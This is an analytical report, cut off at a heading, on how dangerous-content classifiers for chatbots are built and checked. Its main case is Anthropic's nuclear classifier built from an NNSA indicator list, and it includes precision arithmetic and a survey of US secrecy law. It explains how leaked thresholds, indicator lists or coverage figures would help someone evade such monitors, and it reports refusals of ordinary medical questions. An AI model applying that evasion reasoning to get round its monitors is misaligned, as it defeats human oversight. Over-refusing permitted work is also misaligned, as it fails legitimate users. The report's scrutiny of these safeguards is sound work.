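# Transparency of the risk models behind dangerous-content classifiers in nuclear, biological and other sensitive fields

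## What a risk model is, and which parts of it can be published

Companies that offer large language models, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, also run classifiers on people's conversations with those models. A classifier is an automated system that labels a query or an answer, for example as harmful or benign, and the developer then blocks or reviews whatever it flags. Some classifiers screen for spam or malware, and others for help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Most knowledge in these weapons-related fields is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but can also cause harm.

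A risk model is everything that determines what a classifier treats as dangerous: an account of who might cause harm and how, a list of hazardous topics, a set of written rules, and the score at which the classifier flags content. Developers publish some of this but withhold most of it, because a good description of what to watch for in weapons work also partly describes the work itself. As a result, a scientist who is blocked cannot tell whether the rule behind the block is sensible.

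### From threat model to action

Banknote counterfeiting can serve as a harmless stand-in for more sensitive fields. Suppose a developer worries that its model might help forgers, and a user asks, "Which paper feels most like a real banknote, and where can I buy a small amount?" The user may be a forger or someone who makes props for films.

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI system would help them. For counterfeit money, the developer might focus on an amateur with a home printer, reasoning that a criminal gang with its own press has little use for a chatbot. The amateur needs a design, paper, a print run and shops that will accept the notes, and the developer's experts judge that most amateurs give up when they try to get the paper. If the developer published this account, a retired fraud investigator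 could judge whether the experts had picked the right offender and the right step, and whether a chatbot adds anything to what a library offers. But a would-be forger would also learn which step stops most amateurs and could concentrate on it.

That tip is worth little with banknotes, but with weapons it is the main argument against publishing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards launched with Claude Opus 4, outlines the company's threat models but omits the specifics so as not to make attempts at misuse more likely. The threat models concern people with basic technical training, who would have to master processes that often fail at bottleneck steps. Most of the help an AI system could give them would come through repeated exchanges over a long time. This outline is enough for a reader to work out that the safeguards do not aim to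 stop single, commonly available facts, which Anthropic confirms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is similar. Its summary describes the threat from known chemical and biological weapons in one sentence about individuals or small groups with limited resources, and one of its appendices appears only as a heading marked as redacted.

Experts use the threat model to draw up either an indicator list, which names topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is moving towards weapons work, or a hazard taxonomy, which sorts dangerous content into categories, usually by severity. OpenAI chose a taxonomy for biology. According to *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the company first mapped paths to misuse with outside experts and then drew up a traffic-light scheme. A banknote taxonomy might put imitating security features at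 the top, buying lookalike paper in the middle and the history of banknote design at the bottom.

An outsider who could read the list would look for gaps and for entries so broad that they also catch bookbinders. How much a forger gains from the list depends on how detailed it is. He would learn nothing from the heading "paper", but an entry that names weights, finishes and suppliers would save him weeks. He could also look for what the list omits. Much of the later argument about partial publication concerns how coarse a list can become before it is no longer worth checking.

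Next, somebody has to turn topics into rules. Anthropic calls its written rules a constitution and sorts uses of its models into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but touch on the threat model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the method, includes a short sample of rules that allows explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. For banknotes, the rules would prohibit advice on making a note that will pass as genuine and permit advice to a shopkeeper on testing notes. The user who asked about paper gave no purpose, so the rules also need to cover her case. They could treat the sourcing of lookalike paper as prohibited unless the conversation shows a purpose such as film props.

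That line is a judgement about whom to inconvenience, so people can debate it without expertise in forgery. Publishing the rules would therefore bring more scrutiny than publishing any other part of a risk model. Sharma and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that a reader can see the intended behaviour from the categories. But a dishonest user would also learn which purposes count in his favour. Developers already face outside pressure to publish a coarse version of the rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them on, among other things, whether they disclose which model behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit.

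The developer then needs labeled examples to train and test the classifier. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write queries for every category in the constitution, together with harmful and harmless answers, and expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing them. They added ordinary harmless queries to reduce false alarms. Such a set would include our query about paper, labeled "harmful", and a nearly identical query that mentions a school play, labeled "benign". Outsiders given a sample could relabel it and count the disagreements to test whether the rules work as their writers intended. In weapons fields, the harmful half of the set is probably the worst thing to release, because it may contain answers as well as questions. The benign half is far safer. In less dangerous fields, a tester can release everything. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial filter for fraud,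 gambling harm and bullying and published all 2,332 invented test messages, none of which contains working instructions.

Training produces a classifier that gives each text a score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this score as the probability that the content is harmful, and warns that filters may block legitimate scientific queries at a high rate. The developer chooses the threshold. If the query about paper scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 blocks it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Sharma and colleagues' system uses the classifier to rescore an answer as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. Outsiders would want to know the error rates at the chosen threshold, while someone with bad intentions would want the exact threshold or, better still, a copy of the classifier to test queries on. Sharma and colleagues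 say they omit certain details to keep the system secure.

The last part is the action. A developer can refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model (a fallback), send the conversation to a human reviewer, or ban the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds a milder option, where a flag inserts extra instructions that steer the model's reply. The prop maker might get a fallback answer that describes banknote paper in general terms without naming a supplier. If the same account sent thirty such questions in a month, a person might read the thread and close the account. In a real case, OpenAI suspended accounts after hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

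A bare list of possible actions gives a malicious reader almost no help, though knowing what separates a refusal from a human review would help him. Outsiders could check whether the penalties are proportionate and whether anyone hears appeals. They could also check that the system is switched on, which they cannot learn from reading the constitution. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts from the company's own August report that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging for eleven months on Anthropic's platforms for paid human feedback.

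### Four audiences

A developer can share different parts of its risk model with different audiences, but anything it makes public also reaches people who want to misuse it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, would publish design, evaluation methods, governance and high-level hazards, and keep test attacks, filter thresholds and known bypasses in trusted channels. It draws on the history of open-source software, where openness shortened the time to fix flaws, although critics had feared that public code would help attackers. The analogy fits a classifier's rules, which a developer can rewrite in a day. It fits a hazard list badly, because a fact about which step of weapons work is hardest stays true after publication and can't be patched like a software flaw.

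Affected users are people with legitimate questions that a classifier flags. The prop maker needs to know that a classifier stopped her, under which broad rule, and whom to ask for an exemption, but she doesn't need the list. Anthropic grants vetted organisations exemptions from some classifiers. Users often don't even know that a classifier stopped them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on medical board-exam questions and routine diagnoses of metabolic disease. These requests looked nothing like the content Anthropic says its biology classifier targets, and the testers could not determine from outside whether that classifier had caused the refusals.

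Vetted outsiders, such as auditors and university researchers, can see more if they accept conditions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that details of particular classifiers could expose weaknesses, and proposes that developers send such documents to trusted third parties through the encrypted transfer tools that auditors already use. It also notes that a developer may withhold evidence because it shows weak safety practices. Only someone who has seen the original of a redacted document can tell which reason applies, so somebody has to appoint an outside reviewer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by August 2026.

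Governments write some risk models and read others, and as readers they tend to get more information than the public does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises its government more detailed information, and that Anthropic commits to notifying a US agency when a model needs more than baseline protections. Anthropic (2026) also reports passing intelligence about misuse to authorities where appropriate. Governments that write risk models hold knowledge that the developer may not see at all.

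Three levels of secrecy matter here. By law, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information. Controlled unclassified information is US government information that is not classified but whose handling and release law or policy restricts. Anyone may read and share public information. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from a list of indicators that the US nuclear agency had prepared at a level it could share with the company. The agency is well placed to check the classifier, but badly placed to check the list because it prepared the list itself.

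### Error rates when harmful queries are rare

Error rates are the easiest part of the chain to publish, since they tell a forger very little. They also mislead easily. Three quantities need keeping apart:

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful queries that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign queries that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged queries that are harmful.

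A tester can measure the first two on any set of labelled examples. Precision depends on something else as well, the base rate, meaning the share of harmful queries in the traffic. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Correct flags make up d·b of all queries, and false flags make up f·(1−b), so

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1−b)).

Suppose the banknote classifier catches 95% of harmful queries (d = 0.95), wrongly flags 1% of benign ones (f = 0.01), and meets one harmful query in a thousand (b = 0.001). Out of a million queries, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier flags 950 of them. Of the 999,000 benign queries it flags 9,990. Precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 9%, and more than nine flags in ten fall on people like the prop maker. With the same d and f, only the base rate has to change for the result to look excellent or dismal:

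| Share of harmful queries | Harmful queries flagged, per million | Benign queries flagged, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not show this. When one query in a thousand is harmful, the classifier is 99% accurate, but a useless filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

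Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false-positive rate limits systems that detect computer break-ins. Because break-ins are rare, even large gains in detection barely improve precision. He also drew on studies of plant operators to argue that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, which matters for any developer who relies on human reviewers. Tuzhykov's audit shows how low precision can fall in a current product when harmful messages are rare. One detector, for messages that recruit people to launder money, reached 96.2% accuracy on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless messages. If 1% of real messages were harmful, its precision could be as low as 12.8%, on cautious assumptions about sampling error.

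For weapons queries, even one in a thousand is probably far too high an estimate. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a model search the 133 million contractor exchanges its filters had missed, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not ordinary users, and the search may have missed things, but the counts still give a rough idea of how rare such queries are.

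Developers have responded by lowering f. Anthropic reports that a later system, in which a first flag only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. With f at that rate and d still at 0.95, precision is about 66% when one query in a thousand is harmful and about 2% when one in a hundred thousand is. Because precision varies this much with the base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting it over a plausible range of base rates and stating the one assumed. A precision of 2% may be acceptable for a flag that triggers a second automated check, but it would be indefensible for a ban.

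All these figures depend on the list being right, and better statistics cannot change that. Testers count hits and false alarms against labels, which follow written rules based on the list. If the banknote list had left out paper, every forger's question about paper would count as benign, and the detection rate would still be 95%. If the list were too broad, the prop maker's question would count as harmful, and flagging it would count as a success. Error rates measure how well a classifier follows its list, but the list is the part that developers and governments are least willing to show, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it is right.

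## The US nuclear agency's indicator list and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, wrote the indicator list behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Neither the agency nor the company has published the list, but in August 2025 Anthropic published an account of their work together, along with three figures from a test. Those figures support weaker conclusions than Anthropic drew from them.

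### From secret tests to a list that a company could read

The work began with red teaming, in which experts test a system by trying to make it misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in such a setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates the formal partnership to February 2024, two months before the testing began.

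Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found in the pilot, and it still does not publish the results of NNSA's evaluations. The system card has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk, compared with about a dozen pages on biological risk. Anthropic does not run its own evaluations of nuclear risk. It relies on NNSA, which shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information. So Anthropic probably knows roughly how its model performed, but not which answers worried the testers or why.

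After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working on safeguards. NNSA gave Anthropic a set of indicators meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says only that the list's classification level allowed NNSA to share it with company staff, so the list is probably controlled unclassified information.

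NNSA had to list signs that someone is trying to build a nuclear weapon without revealing what a weapons builder needs to know. Suppose a central bank knows from secret tests that one security feature defeats nearly all amateur forgers. It could ask an AI company to watch for people who want to copy security features and buy materials in small amounts, without naming that feature. The company's classifier would then catch a forger who asks about security features in general, but it might miss one who asks a narrow, innocent-sounding question about the decisive feature, because the company wouldn't know that the feature matters. A list coarse enough for uncleared staff can therefore be weakest where the secret knowledge would have helped most. Only people who know both the list and the secrets can judge whether NNSA's list has this flaw.

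### Testing without secrets or user data

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels nuclear conversations as they happen. They could not test it the obvious way, by having NNSA's weapons experts label real conversations, because the agency had to keep classified knowledge to itself and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

They got round this with synthetic (invented) prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the system based on NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of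 prompts at more than 300.

This arrangement is a sensible solution to the confidentiality problem, and other agencies with secrets could copy it. But it also makes the test easier than it looks, because the classifier came from NNSA's list and the test prompts came from NNSA's examples. A danger that the agency had overlooked would probably be missing from both, and the score would not reflect the omission.

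A team that adjusts a classifier after each round of testing and then measures it on the same prompts will get results that overstate its performance. A fresh set of prompts for the final measurement would remove the problem, but Anthropic does not say whether it used one. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, which adds to this concern, although a short news item may have described two separate sets as one.

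### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, produced no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Axios first described this 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had marked as harmful, and later corrected the story. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful, a false-positive rate of 5.2% would produce about 55 false flags for every correct one, whereas a miss rate of 5.2% means that about one weapons query in nineteen goes undetected.

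Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) made a different mistake by giving building nuclear reactors as an example of a conversation the tool can block. NNSA designed the list to allow discussion of nuclear energy. Anyone who could read even the list's headings could have caught the error before publication.

Anthropic gave no exact counts, but a reader can reconstruct them fairly closely. Because there were no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt. Misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so

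share of harmful prompts = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%.

The prompt counts must be whole numbers, which narrows the range further. For a set of more than 300 prompts, the fewest misses that fit both published percentages is 12, which implies 312 to 320 prompts, of which 79 to 91 are benign. A somewhat larger set with 13 or 14 misses would also fit, but would change little. About 80 benign prompts is a reasonable working estimate.

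"Zero false positives" therefore means none in about 80 benign prompts. If the classifier's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it wrongly flags none of 80 benign prompts is (1−f)^80, which drops to 5% when f reaches 3.7%. At the usual 5% threshold, the test is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.7%.

A classifier that looks for something rare could be anywhere from excellent to nearly useless, depending on where it falls in that range. The table uses the precision formula given earlier, with the detection rate held at 94.8%.

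| True false-positive rate | Chance of no false flag in 80 benign prompts | Precision if 1 nuclear conversation in 100 is harmful | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 1% | 45% | 49% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 21% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

In the bottom row, if one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the classifier would correctly flag 948 out of a million nuclear conversations and wrongly flag about 37,000, so only one flag in forty would be right. Nothing suggests that the true false-positive rate is that high, and it may well be far lower. But even a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1%, like the banknote classifier's, would produce no false flags on this test almost half the time.

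A larger test would have settled much of this. Anthropic would have needed roughly 3,200 benign prompts without a false flag to show, with the same confidence, that at least half of all flags are correct when one conversation in a thousand is harmful. That is about forty times as many prompts as it seems to have used. Harmless questions about reactors, radiotherapy and arms control are easy to generate and contain no secrets. NNSA staff would need some time to check the labels, but not much when the prompts are plainly benign.

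The estimate of the detection rate is more reliable. Twelve misses among about 230 harmful prompts are consistent with a true detection rate between about 91% and 97%, but only for harmful prompts of the same kind. Anthropic describes its synthetic data as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and someone who wants to avoid notice will not write prompts that are so clearly harmful.

The headline figure of 96% accuracy is the least informative, because it depends on the mix of prompts. About a quarter of the prompts were benign; if half had been, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. The team may have chosen mostly harmful prompts because it worried more about misses than about false alarms. That would be a reasonable priority for a first test, but it left only the smaller part of the data for measuring the false-positive rate, which determines how many innocent people the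 classifier flags.

### False flags in real traffic

Anthropic inferred from the test that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". The same announcement reports that Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude conversations, and that the classifier flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. This is evidence that the test had not captured how people really talk about nuclear weapons. News is not education, medicine or research, so these flags do not strictly contradict Anthropic's statement, but the test's zero false positives did not carry over to real traffic.

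A classifier for banknote forgery could make the same mistake. When a big forgery trial is in the news, thousands of people ask a chatbot how the gang did it, and many of their questions sound like a forger's. A test set written before the trial would contain few or no such questions. False positives of this kind also cluster around news events, so a developer couldn't reliably use the average rate from a quiet month to predict the rate during the trial.

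Anthropic used a second tool, hierarchical summarization, on the Middle East conversations. It reviews many flagged conversations together instead of one at a time, and with that extra context it correctly identified the exchanges as harmless talk about current events. A second stage like this can greatly increase precision. Suppose the classifier had the worst false-positive rate in the table, 3.7%, and the second stage cleared 99 of every 100 false flags while keeping all the correct ones. At one harmful conversation in a thousand, precision would rise from 2.5% to about 72%. The second stage would then matter more to innocent users than the classifier does, but Anthropic has published no error rates for it.

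Anthropic also says that the classifier proved useful after deployment by catching concerning content. In its example, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, since the testers were not writing prompts to fit the list. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of their prompts the classifier missed, and it gives no example of a real user caught attempting misuse. Such users may be extremely rare, or the company may prefer not to discuss them.

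Synthetic data cannot fix a weakness in how flags are reviewed in live use. NNSA validated labels for invented prompts, but Anthropic decides whether the classifier was right to flag a real conversation. The information barrier that made synthetic prompts necessary remains, so Anthropic judges the conversation without the agency's secrets, and the agency cannot routinely see the conversation. This hardly matters for the Middle East chats, because anyone can recognise a discussion of the news. It matters for a technical conversation that looks routine to a member of a safeguards team but alarming to a weapons designer. Judging by the published description, nobody could spot that kind of miss.

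### What is public and what is not

The public can read about the process in some detail and about the content hardly at all.

| Part of the risk model | What the public can read | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A general statement about helping people with basic technical training to create, obtain and deploy weapons, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alike | Any account specific to nuclear weapons |
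| Indicators | Their purpose, and the benign subjects they should let through | The list itself, including its headings and length |
| Written rules | Nothing beyond the general aim | How Anthropic turned indicators into labels, and how it treats borderline cases |
| Test set | Its approximate size and how the two sides made it | The prompts, their labels and the exact counts |
| Test results | Detection rate, false positives and accuracy | Results on prompts that the team did not use for adjustments |
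| Operation | That the classifier monitors "a percentage" of traffic | The percentage, the threshold and the live error rates |
| Action | That a second tool reviews flagged conversations | What happens to a user whose conversation stays flagged |

The usual reason for withholding the indicators and the harmful prompts is that publishing them could help people evade the classifier. The reason for withholding the percentage of traffic it monitors is less obvious, but someone planning misuse would learn from a low figure that they had a good chance of going unnoticed.

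Other omissions are harder to justify. Publishing the exact counts from the test, or the number of conversations in a month that the classifier flagged and Anthropic later judged benign, would reveal nothing about weapons. A sample of the benign prompts would have let nuclear engineers and doctors judge whether the prompts resemble their own questions, although a large enough sample might partly reveal where the classifier separates benign prompts from harmful ones.

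### Whether there is anything to guard

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

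She is probably right about the training data. Anthropic lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, the work of paid contractors, conversations that users have agreed to share and material generated in-house, and none of these sounds like a source of classified weapons designs. Claude is therefore unlikely to recite a secret, but it could still help. A model can explain difficult public physics, find the relevant paper among thousands, or spot a mistake in somebody's plan, and a person who is stuck may value this more than a secret. Experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted about the security of civilian nuclear sites took this possibility seriously. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* puts the ability to gather and combine scattered public information first among the ways AI might help an attacker, though it calls the list preliminary. The experts were considering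 theft and sabotage rather than weapons design, but the mechanism is the same.

Khlaaf also assumes that the classifier exists to stop Claude from leaking dangerous information. But NNSA's indicators mark conversations that look like weapons development, so the classifier can identify someone who is trying to build a weapon even when Claude's answers are useless. If that is its main purpose, her argument does not address it, and the false-positive rate matters more, because a flag casts suspicion on a person instead of only withholding an answer.

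The charge that the classifier is theatre is harder to dismiss. If nobody builds a nuclear weapon with Claude's help, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier worked or there was never any danger. The Forum's document lends some support to the suspicion that the danger is small. It identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor, and suggests that strengthening the physical and digital protection of nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do. The Forum represents AI developers, including Anthropic, so it has no motive to play down their safeguards.

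Anthropic's published case for the classifier is precautionary. The company argues that as models become more capable, it has to monitor whether they could give users dangerous technical knowledge. That is a good reason to test a model, but whether it also justifies monitoring users depends on what the tests found. NNSA thought it worthwhile to write a list of indicators after testing Claude for a year, which is some evidence that the people best able to judge saw a problem worth guarding against. But a cautious agency would equally have written one after finding very little. Khlaaf's conclusion that the classifier is pointless goes further than her argument allows, but publishing the red-team results would address her argument far better than any detection rate. Even a one-line summary would help, such as whether Claude gave NNSA's testers anything beyond what a good library offers.

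### Other developers, and the partnership in 2026

Anthropic wanted the project to serve as a blueprint and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build a similar safeguard in partnership with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Anthropic could share the method of synthetic prompts with anyone, but the indicators came from the government under restrictions. Its mention of a partnership with NNSA suggests that each new company would have to deal with the agency directly.

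The Forum's public documents don't name any developer that has adopted the list. Its research update on nuclear security, which followed a series of workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, doesn't mention the list or Anthropic's classifier. It mentions classifiers only briefly, as one safeguard developers could apply. The Forum focused on theft and sabotage rather than weapons development because the experts warned that progress on weapons development is difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. NNSA's list was an attempt to overcome that barrier for one company, but the Forum still describes the barrier as significant for AI developers generally.

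This is weak evidence that nobody else uses the list. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says the Forum releases material on the subject only after careful expert review, because publications could themselves spread hazardous information or draw attention to it. A company could have received the indicators without any public trace, so users of other chatbots cannot tell whether the same list governs their conversations. If several developers did adopt the list, they would share its mistakes. A topic missing from it would be missing at every company, when a rival using a different list might have covered it. An independent check of the list would therefore be more valuable if many developers used it.

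The future of the original partnership is also uncertain. When Anthropic announced a broader, multi-year collaboration with the Department of Energy on scientific research, it listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department. The February 2026 system card still described the NNSA evaluations as ongoing. Then Anthropic fell out with the administration over military uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts with the company and all uses of its technology, but did not say what would happen to the nuclear testing.

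Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without the agency, since it has the list and runs the software on its own systems. Keeping the list and classifier up to date would be harder. NNSA staff have to use Claude to red-team it, which seems to be directly prohibited by an order against using Anthropic's technology, and without new tests the agency would have less reason to revise its indicators as models improve. Anthropic had also relied entirely on outside partners to measure nuclear risk. If the review ended NNSA's part in that work, nobody with access to the relevant secrets would be checking whether newer Claude models have capabilities that the list does not cover.

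## US rules for classified and for controlled unclassified information

US law has four regimes for sensitive nuclear information, and they differ in who may read a document, the penalties for leaking it and whether an outsider can get it released. In its account of the NNSA indicator list, Anthropic does not name the regime that covers the list, but the legal texts make some regimes more likely than others.

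### Classified knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, defined as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data belong to this category even if no official has marked them, and they leave it only when the government removes them. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column for lawyers, reports that the government claimed it did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked a piece of information, only that the information fitted the definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires. On that reading, a new weapon design that a physicist works out at home is Restricted Data as soon as it is written down.

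Read literally, the definition also covers much ordinary reactor physics. Yet one of the Act's stated aims, set out in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, is to spread scientific knowledge about atomic energy to allow the "free interchange of ideas and criticism". The definition is compatible with that aim only if officials keep declassifying information.

According to the chapter *Classification* in the Defense Department's Nuclear Weapons Handbook (2020), an authorised official can classify national security information only after judging that disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The official then picks one of three levels (confidential, secret or top secret) and sets a date for automatic declassification. Restricted Data is classified without any such decision and has no automatic declassification date, so it stays classified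 unless the Department of Energy, which alone has the authority, declassifies it.

Access to both kinds requires a clearance and a need to know, and a senior post does not count as a need. The indicator list is probably unclassified, since Anthropic's staff worked from it.

### Controlled but unclassified knowledge

In 1981 Congress added section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act, which created the category Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). The section, *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021) in the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Energy restrict unclassified information on three subjects: the design of certain nuclear facilities, the physical protection of facilities and nuclear material, and weapons information that used to be Restricted Data. The Secretary may do so only if release is expected to significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production,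 theft, diversion or sabotage, and must apply the minimum restrictions needed.

That test is easier to meet than it sounds, because one clause lets the Secretary, in judging the danger, consider how likely the harm would be if the information had never been available. Suppose a forgery technique is already in two obscure books. One more copy adds little risk compared with the world as it is, but the clause lets the Secretary compare it with a world in which nobody had ever printed the technique, and by that comparison the added risk is considerable.

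The Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, narrow the category further. The information must belong to the government or come from it, and it must concern atomic energy defence programmes. Basic science is exempt. Officials may not use the label to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, so NNSA could not lawfully use it to conceal that its list was poor.

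Weapons information can be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) only if it was once Restricted Data. The indicator list could therefore qualify if it was built from declassified weapons knowledge, but probably not if it contains only general warning signs that were never classified.

UCNI is one category within a wider programme for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a 2010 executive order established. Before then, agencies invented their own markings and applied them inconsistently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), an agency may restrict unclassified information only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or specifically permits it, and only under a category in a public registry. If NNSA marked its list as CUI, it had to choose a category, and anyone who knew the category could look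 up its legal basis. NNSA or Anthropic could name the category without revealing any indicators.

| Regime | How information enters it | Who may see it | What unauthorised release costs | Who can contest the marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | It fits the definition in the Act | Cleared people with a need to know | Fine or prison; a court can also forbid publication | People with access; members of the public can request release and appeal |
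| National security information | An authorised official decides | Cleared people with a need to know | Loss of clearance, possible prosecution | People with access; members of the public can request release and appeal |
| UCNI | The Energy Department applies the tests in section 148 | People who need it for government-authorised work; others on written request | Up to $337,966 per violation, and possible prosecution | Information requesters, in federal court; authorised holders, through the agency |
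| Other CUI | It falls in a registered category | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | Whatever the underlying law or sharing agreement provides | Authorised holders, through the agency and then the National Archives |

The UCNI rules would have suited Anthropic well. They allow routine access for members of an organisation that has a formal agreement with the government, including members who are not US citizens. Anyone else may request access by writing to the responsible official and describing the information and the purpose. They can expect a decision, or a date for one, within 30 days. The official weighs how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to leak or misuse it. Successful applicants may not pass the information on. If the list is UCNI, a university researcher could apply to read it.

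The process for contesting a marking is less useful to outsiders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *CUI Program Management* (2026) directs authorised holders who think a marking is wrong to tell the agency, and protects them from retribution. They can also complain anonymously, but this gives them little protection when few people hold the document. A nuclear engineer whom the classifier wrongly blocks has no copy of the document and so cannot contest its marking. Anthropic has a copy but little reason to challenge the agency that supplied it.

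### Why a list of topics is sensitive

Officials who mark documents every day follow classification guides, written instructions listing which facts are secret and at what level, rather than deciding afresh each time. A guide is sensitive even if it doesn't include the secrets themselves. Suppose a central bank's guide listed the weight of its paper as public and the order in which it applies the inks as secret. A forger who read the guide would not learn the order, but he would learn that it matters and that he can stop worrying about the weight. Agencies therefore tend to restrict access to their guides.

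An indicator list gives the same kind of help, because each entry shows a reader that experts with access to secrets consider a topic worth watching. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the current rule on Restricted Data, warns that officials can damage national security by commenting on published information that is or may be secret. Most rumours about weapons are wrong, so confirmation from somebody who knows singles out the true ones. Even an indicator list drawn entirely from textbooks would amount to official comment on their contents.

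Compilation adds to the problem. The Nuclear Weapons Handbook cautions that unclassified pieces of information on the internet can be classified in aggregate. The reasoning is that most of the work in a hard technical project is finding the relevant facts, and a good compilation saves the reader that work. UCNI raises a similar problem for information that is not classified. Officials cannot control a document that is already widely available to the public, but the Code of Federal Regulations lets them control the same information in another document that is not. So NNSA could restrict its list even if every topic on it appeared in a public library.

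This argument has no obvious stopping point, because every textbook chapter and review article is a compilation that saves its readers time. To apply the argument sensibly, someone has to judge how much time a particular list saves a particular kind of reader.

### The Progressive case

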